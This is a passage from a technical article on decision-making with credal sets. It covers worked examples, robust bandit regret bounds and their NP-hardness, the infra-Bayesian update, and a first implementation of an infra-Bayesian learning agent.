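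- **Corrupted tissue images.** The competitors included two methods that train a network to reduce its worst losses, called SQwash and AdaCVaR. The new method matched or beat them on the worst losses at every level of corruption, with a slightly higher average loss when the corruption was mild.
- **Triage.** The training data contained only about six examples of an unusual form of sepsis. A standard classifier had an average cost of 1.63, and its worst 10% of cases cost 10.2 on average. The new method reduced the latter figure to 6.7 and had an average cost of 1.97. Applying the same decision rule to the standard classifier or to an ensemble's credal sets also reduced the worst costs, but roughly tripled the average cost because nearly everyone went to intensive care.
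- **Driving.** A simulated car could take a short route with a 27% chance of crashing or a longer, safe one. The credal agent never crashed. An agent with the same attitude to risk but a single estimate took the short route as long as the data contained no crashes.

The triage results support the claim that credal sets help most when data are scarce. With 30 examples of the unusual sepsis instead of six, the ensemble's sets did slightly better than the new sets (6.36 against 6.49).

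The driving result also depends on how much weight the agent gives to avoiding crashes. The short route had an expected reward of 20.4 and the safe one 14, so an agent that only maximized expected reward would have been right to risk the short route.

The researchers chose α = 0.95 for triage and 0.15 for driving. In their tests on medical images, a very low α made the predictions almost uniform, which limited the worst losses but performed poorly on average. They note that the method depends on how well the network represents similarity and has no formal guarantee that the sets contain the truth.

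### Choosing from a record of past results

An agent may not even be able to list the states. *Empirical Decision Theory* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with a record of which act led to which result. In its example, an employee clocks out with one of five coloured cards, and an unknown mechanism adds money to a canteen account. After five tries with each card, red has the highest average, 3.40 euros, followed by green with 3.00.

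To allow for errors in the record, Jansen and colleagues build a linear-vacuous credal set around each card's observed frequencies. In this set, a share γ of the probability can be distributed in any way. If payments range from 0 to 7 euros, red's lower expectation is 3.40(1 − γ) and green's upper expectation is 3.00(1 − γ) + 7γ. These are equal when γ is about 0.054, so interval dominance no longer rejects green if more than about 5% of the probability is in doubt.

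This protects against a few bad records, but not against a mechanism that responds to the employee's choices. Jansen and colleagues describe one that puts the system in a favourable state whenever the employee tries the red card and in a poor state otherwise. Red then looks best in the record, although every other card yields more in every state.

They also used the method to test whether politeness affects ChatGPT's answers. In August 2025, they asked GPT-5 to explain the board game Go in exactly 20 words, using a neutral prompt 11 times, a polite one 14 times and a rude one 10 times. They scored each answer on how predictable its text was and how well it fitted the prompt. They assumed only that better scores are preferable, without fixing how much each score matters.

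None of the three prompts was clearly better than another, so none was ruled out. A statistical test at the 5% level also supported keeping the neutral prompt. This conclusion would hold even if about 15% of the answers for each prompt were arbitrary, but there were so few answers that this is only one or two per prompt. Jansen and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration of the method, not as evidence about politeness.

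### Are the bounds themselves arbitrary?

To say that p lies between 0.28 and 0.70, an agent must supply two precise numbers, although a credal set is meant to spare it from inventing even one. An agent with a vague opinion has no reason to prefer 0.28 to 0.27 as the lower bound. Elga argued that evidence too thin to fix a probability should not fix a price, and it seems that such evidence should not fix the bounds either.

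Some bounds come directly from evidence, like those from the cheap blood test described earlier. For vaguer opinions, an agent that uses interval dominance, maximality or E-admissibility can choose bounds wide enough to be confident in them. Under these rules, widening the bounds can add acts to the set the rule permits but cannot remove any, so the agent does not need to know the exact limits of its opinion.

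Putting a probability distribution over the possible bounds would not help, because if the agent averaged over them, it would again have a single p that the evidence does not support.

The agent can also check whether the exact bounds matter. For each rule, the table shows the smallest change to one of the coin's bounds that alters the choice:

| Rule | Choice with p from 0.28 to 0.70 | Smallest change that alters it | Effect |
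|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | lower bound falls to 0.26 | act 4 survives |
| Maximality | 1, 2, 3, 5 | lower bound falls to 0.26 | act 4 survives |
| E-admissibility | 1, 2, 3 | upper bound falls below 0.667 | act 1 is rejected |
| Γ-maximin | 5 | lower bound rises above 0.35 | switches to act 3 |
| Γ-maximax | 2 | lower bound rises above 0.30, or upper bound above 0.72 | switches to act 1 |
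| Minimax regret | 5 | lower bound rises above 0.31 | switches to act 3 |
| Levi's two-stage rule | 3 | upper bound falls below 0.43 | switches to act 2 |

An agent that rejects act 4 under maximality therefore only has to be confident that p is above 0.26, not that 0.28 is exactly right. If it is slightly wrong and p is 0.25, act 4 is worth only 0.025 more than act 5, the act that eliminated it.

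Small changes can matter much more under a rule that must pick one act. If the lower bound rises from 0.28 to 0.31, Γ-maximax switches from act 2 to act 1, which is worth 1.52 less than act 2 at p = 0.31. This gives an agent good reason to question the bound or the rule.

When the constraints come from data, the agent can also avoid fixing α in advance. With six heads in ten tosses, act 3 is E-admissible at every α, act 1 only if α is at most 0.91, and act 2 only if α is at most 0.44. The agent still has to decide how poorly a value of p can fit the data before ruling it out, but it can see which acts depend on that decision.

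## Can an agent learn to choose well when each hypothesis is a credal set?

Methods that build a credal set from data usually assume that the observations come from a fixed probability distribution, so the set shrinks as the data accumulate. Sometimes the probabilities keep changing for reasons the agent cannot model, and no amount of data will determine them. An agent that faces the same kind of choice many times may still be able to learn which credal set the outcomes come from, or at least enough about it to choose well.

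### Robust bandits

*Bandit* problems model repeated choice. In every round, the agent picks an act (an "arm"), sees an outcome and collects a reward. In a *stochastic* bandit, each act has one fixed distribution over outcomes, which the agent doesn't know. In an *adversarial* bandit, the rewards can vary arbitrarily from round to round, but the known guarantees require either a small number of acts or rewards that depend on the act in some regular way.

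The researcher Vanessa Kosoy introduced a version with credal sets in a 2024 thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). Kosoy now calls these problems "robust bandits". A hypothesis assigns a credal set to every act, and the agent knows the list of possible hypotheses but not which one is true. In each round:

1. the agent picks an act;
2. an adversary picks any distribution from that act's true credal set;
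3. the agent sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives a reward, which is a known function of the act and the outcome.

The adversary stands for whatever the true hypothesis leaves open and need not be a real opponent. Its choices can depend on everything that has happened so far. Since each act has its own credal set, we can drop the earlier assumption that the act does not influence the state.

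The journal version of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of setting a city's traffic lights. Residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema. Their expected total number of trips is an unknown constant, but the split between the two destinations depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. Each hypothesis therefore fixes the total and leaves the split to the adversary. Suppose every light has a 60-second cycle, so a light that is red for r seconds delays the average driver by r²/120 seconds. With 20 seconds of red towards the beach and 40 towards the cinema, the average delay is 3.3 seconds for beach drivers and 13.3 for cinema drivers, so in the worst case everyone goes to the cinema. With 30 seconds of red on each road, the average delay is 7.5 seconds whatever the split.

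### Regret against a lower expectation

The benchmark V* is the highest lower expectation of any act under the true hypothesis. An agent that knew the hypothesis and used Γ-maximin could guarantee itself this much per round. *Cumulative regret* over T rounds is

R_T = T × V* − (expected total reward).

An agent learns successfully if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T for every hypothesis on the list and every adversary, because its average regret per round then shrinks to zero.

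Suppose one act has a mean reward known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.9, and another has a mean of exactly 0.5. The lower expectations are 0.4 and 0.5, so the benchmark is 0.5. An agent that always takes the second act has zero regret, even if the first act's mean was actually 0.9. An agent that always takes the first act could have a regret per round anywhere from −0.4 to 0.1. Kosoy acknowledges that this standard is weaker than the usual one for adversarial bandits, which compares the agent with the best single act in hindsight.

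To give the agent something to learn in this example, we add a second hypothesis under which the two acts swap roles. The benchmark is still 0.5, but the agent no longer knows which act guarantees it. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and there are 10,000 rounds. The agent can start with the first act and switch permanently to the second if its total reward ever falls 200 below half the number of rounds played.

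- If the first act has a mean of exactly 0.5, its total after 10,000 rounds has a standard deviation of 50, so the agent will almost never switch by mistake.
- If the first act is the uncertain one, the agent loses about 200 at most, because after the switch it averages 0.5.

With T rounds, the same rule uses a threshold of 2√T, so regret grows like √T. The agent may never discover which hypothesis is true, because an adversary could keep the uncertain act's mean at 0.5 forever, but in that case the agent's ignorance causes no regret.

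An agent with only a few acts to choose from can learn to choose well whatever the credal sets look like. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that an agent with finitely many acts can use Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits that picks acts at random and favours those that have given high rewards. With n acts, its total reward over T rounds is within about √(nT) of what any fixed act would have earned, and the best act earns at least V* per round on average. This is little help with the traffic lights, where there are infinitely many acts.

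### Why the hypotheses are equations

With an infinite menu of acts, the agent must use the acts it has tried to infer something about those it hasn't. Kosoy therefore requires each hypothesis to consist of linear equations on the mean outcome, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips equals 0.6". Kosoy found that simple inequality hypotheses of the form "the mean reward is at least this much" often lead to poor regret bounds, although inequalities would be more natural for many polyhedral credal sets.

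The published paper leaves out the argument, but an example shows what can go wrong. Let the acts be the directions in a 50-dimensional space. Under each hypothesis, there is a hidden direction θ, and the mean reward of an act x is at least θ·x, the cosine of the angle between them. The benchmark is 1, the mean reward for choosing θ itself. The adversary can set the mean reward to 0.5 for every act more than 60° from θ, and only about one direction in 10,000 is closer. The agent could therefore search for thousands of rounds, falling 0.5 short of the benchmark in each. If the mean reward had to equal θ·x, every act would give information about θ, and 50 well-chosen acts would be enough to find it, apart from noise.

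Kosoy's 2025 algorithm achieves regret of order √T for hypotheses made of equations, but the analysis ignores how long the computation takes. Kosoy and Pathak, in October 2026, gave an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for a special case. Acts x and outcomes y are points in two balls, the reward is a linear function of both, and a hypothesis consists of matrices B and C and a vector d such that the mean outcome satisfies

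Cy + Bx + d = 0.

The adversary may use any distribution whose mean satisfies these equations. The solution set must also pass through the interior of the outcome ball, and the regret bound gets worse as the set gets closer to being tangent to the ball.

In this case the algorithm's regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than √T, because stochastic bandits with linear rewards are a special case and have that lower bound.

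This research is motivated by AI alignment. The premise is that an AI system will need efficient ways to learn even when no hypothesis it can represent fully describes its world, which contains other agents as complex as itself.

### A simpler algorithm

Kosoy and Pathak first present a slower learner, with regret of order T^(2/3), that shows the main idea. Suppose an act is a number x between −1 and 1, an outcome is a point (y₁, y₂) in the unit disc, and the reward is y₁ + y₂. The true hypothesis is that the mean of y₁ is 0.6x, with no further constraint on y₂. For x = 1, the mean of y₁ is 0.6 and the mean of y₂ could be as low as −0.8, so the lower expectation of the reward is −0.2. Every other act has a lower value, so −0.2 is the benchmark.

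The agent writes each act and mean outcome as a single list, here (1, x, y₁, y₂). The lists that satisfy the true equations form a flat subspace through the origin, which the agent wants to learn. It keeps an *ellipsoid* (a stretched ball) of lists that it currently considers possible, small at first, and proceeds in blocks of n rounds:

1. If some act has no possible outcome inside the ellipsoid, play that act for the whole block.
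2. Otherwise, compute each act's lowest reward over the outcomes inside the ellipsoid, and play the act for which this is highest.
3. At the end of the block, average the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it.

The agent is pessimistic about the outcomes it has allowed for, but optimistic in that its ellipsoid leaves out outcomes it has no evidence for. If the adversary never lets y₂ fall below 0.3, the agent may never learn that y₂ can go lower, and again this does no harm.

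A block that stretches the ellipsoid can add as much as n times the range of the rewards to the regret. But each stretch increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, and that volume is bounded, so this happens only about log n times. In any other full block, the average outcome was one that the agent had allowed for, so the agent earned at least what it had computed. This is at most about 1/√n below V*, because averaging n outcomes leaves an error of that size. Total regret is therefore about n + T/√n, ignoring logarithms and constants, and n = T^(2/3) balances the two terms. For a million rounds, this means blocks of 10,000 rounds and regret on the order of 10,000.

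The faster algorithm checks the average after every round and ends the block once the evidence against the current ellipsoid is strong enough, so a large surprise wastes a few rounds instead of a whole block. This reduces the regret to order √T, or 1,000 for a million rounds. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement using the authors' notes.

Step 2 is the hard part computationally, because the agent maximises over acts a minimum over outcomes. Duality turns the minimum into a maximum, much as linear programming duality did for lower expectations. The resulting quadratic program is not convex, but it has only nine constraints in any number of dimensions. An algorithm by Daniel Bienstock can solve such programs to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

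### Polyhedral versions are harder

Small changes to this special case make efficient learning impossible, under standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly. Kosoy and Pathak consider these:

| Change | Is there an efficient learner for every instance? |
|---|---|
| Outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball | No |
| Acts form a simplex instead of a ball | Yes |
| Acts form a polytope, described by linear inequalities | No |
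| The matrix C may depend linearly on the act ("trilinear" constraints) | No |

Each "no" means that the problem has been proved NP-hard. An efficient randomised learner would yield an efficient randomised algorithm for every problem in the class NP, and few researchers think such algorithms exist.

The simplex is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, so the first row covers the kind of polyhedral credal sets used throughout the earlier examples. For any one act, the agent can still find the lower expectation with a linear program, but it is hard to search an infinite menu for the act whose lower expectation is highest. When the acts form a simplex, the agent can treat its corners as a finite menu and run Exp3, but a polytope may have far too many corners for that.

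An n-dimensional cube, which has 2n faces but 2ⁿ corners, shows why. Each corner represents one way to split the n members of a network into two groups, with +1 for one group and −1 for the other. Finding the split with the most links between the groups is known to be NP-hard. Kosoy and Pathak construct a hypothesis under which an act's lower expectation rises with the number of these links, so finding the best act solves the network problem.

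Here the agent cannot plan efficiently even when it knows the true hypothesis. Learning is then hard too, because anyone with an efficient learner could use it to plan efficiently. They could simulate the adversary, let the learner play for a while, and pick one of its acts at random, which would probably be close to the best. Learning can also be hard when planning is easy. In another construction, the best act is to name a hidden group of people, which is trivial for an agent that knows the group. But the adversary can show the same network in every round, and a learner with low regret would then have to find a group in it whose members are all linked to one another, which is also NP-hard.

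Kosoy and Pathak's simplex result extends to a learner that must handle arbitrary linear inequalities on the mean outcome, because such inequalities can cut a ball down to a simplex inside it. They prove no separate theorem about inequality constraints, and particular families of inequalities may still be tractable.

### Does learnability favour Γ-maximin?

Kosoy has also suggested using learnability to choose between decision rules. Suppose a rule scores each policy based on the credal set of histories the policy could lead to. A class of hypotheses is learnable under that rule if one family of policies, chosen without knowing which hypothesis is true, comes arbitrarily close to the best possible score under every hypothesis as the agent becomes more patient. Under Γ-maximin, some natural classes are learnable, such as finite environments in which the agent can always return to where it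 was, so no early mistake is permanent.

Some other rules are not learnable in general, such as one that adds the lower expectations of two different reward functions. Rules whose score never falls when the credal set grows, such as Γ-maximax, seem to be learnable, but Kosoy finds them uninteresting because the agent can in effect assume that nature cooperates.

The Hurwicz rule is also learnable for any fixed weight on the lower expectation, so the argument gives no reason to prefer Γ-maximin to a milder form of pessimism. No one has proved that these are the only learnable rules, even among rules that vary continuously with the credal set. Kosoy poses this as an open problem and thinks a proof would be a new kind of justification for maximin, since the usual axioms do not involve learning.

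Learnability also depends on keeping the hypotheses separate. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) proves that ignoring all data is optimal under maximin in a large class of treatment choice problems. Maximin there takes the worst case over everything the decision maker does not know. A robust-bandit learner takes the worst case only within each hypothesis, and has to keep its regret low whichever hypothesis is true.

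### An update that preserves plans

Robust bandits are part of *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel. Its update rule avoids the conflict between an agent's plans and its later choices under Γ-maximin. Each element of the agent's set has a probability measure μ, a weight λ and a constant b, and assigns the value λE_μ(f) + b to a plan with utility f. The agent ranks plans by their lowest value over the set.

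Suppose the agent observes an event. Let L be 1 in histories where the event happens and 0 elsewhere, and let g be the utility of the agent's plan. Each element changes as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λE_μ[(1 − L)g]).

To update each element, the agent keeps only the part of the measure that fits the observation and adds to the constant whatever its plan would have earned in the branches that did not happen. It then rescales all the elements together. The standard update rescales each measure separately and ignores the branches that did not happen.

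The earlier ticket costs 0.45 and pays 1 if the fair coin landed heads. The agent plans to buy it whether or not the fair coin matches the biased one, which lands heads with probability p between 0.28 and 0.70. If the coins turn out to match, which had a probability of 0.5, the constant is 0.5(0.55 − p), the amount buying would have contributed to the plan's expected utility had they differed.

| After hearing "match" | Standard update | Lowest | Infra-Bayesian update, before rescaling | Lowest |
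|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | p − 0.45 | −0.17 | 0.5(p − 0.45) + 0.5(0.55 − p) = 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0.5(0.55 − p) | −0.075 |

The agent abandons its plan with the standard update but buys with the infra-Bayesian update. The fourth column gives the expected utilities, before the news, of two whole plans that differ only in what the agent does after a match. If the original plan had the highest lower expectation before the news, no departure from it can have a higher value after the infra-Bayesian update. However, the agent must keep track of what it would have done in branches that can no longer occur and let this affect its choice, which an agent that cares only about what can still happen will see no reason to do.

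### A first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues present what they call the first working agent of this kind. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting state. Because the update is linear before rescaling, it creates no new extreme points, so the agent stores only the extreme points that can determine a lowest value. When the set had one element, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems.

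In another test, the reward probabilities of two acts could change every round, within 0.3 to 0.7 for one and 0.4 to 0.8 for the other. The agent always took the second act, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents it outperformed had priors concentrated on a corner of the allowed range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have made the same choice, and that neither kind of agent learns anything in this test.

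The main test of learning has two acts, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and one that does so with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 act also has a small chance of yielding −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over which act is which but assigns no probabilities to whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents in the table choose whichever act has the higher expected reward.

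| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Regret here is relative to an agent that knows the true world, a stricter benchmark than V*. The figures imply runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of disaster each time the agent takes the trapped act. In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with an accurate prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, though, its median regret was almost 100 times the Bayesian's. Taking the worse act in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret per round, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent took it in 99 of the 100 rounds.

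Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In this test, that happens because the agent never checks whether the world is safe, even though this stays fixed throughout a run. It could find out by treating "safe" and "risky" as separate hypotheses, but in a risky world each try has a 1% chance of disaster, so the first disaster takes 100 tries on average, for an expected regret of 960. In a safe world, experimenting gains 0.4 per round, so it would take 2,400 rounds to gain that much. An agent with only 100 rounds therefore has good reason not to experiment unless it is confident that the world is safe.
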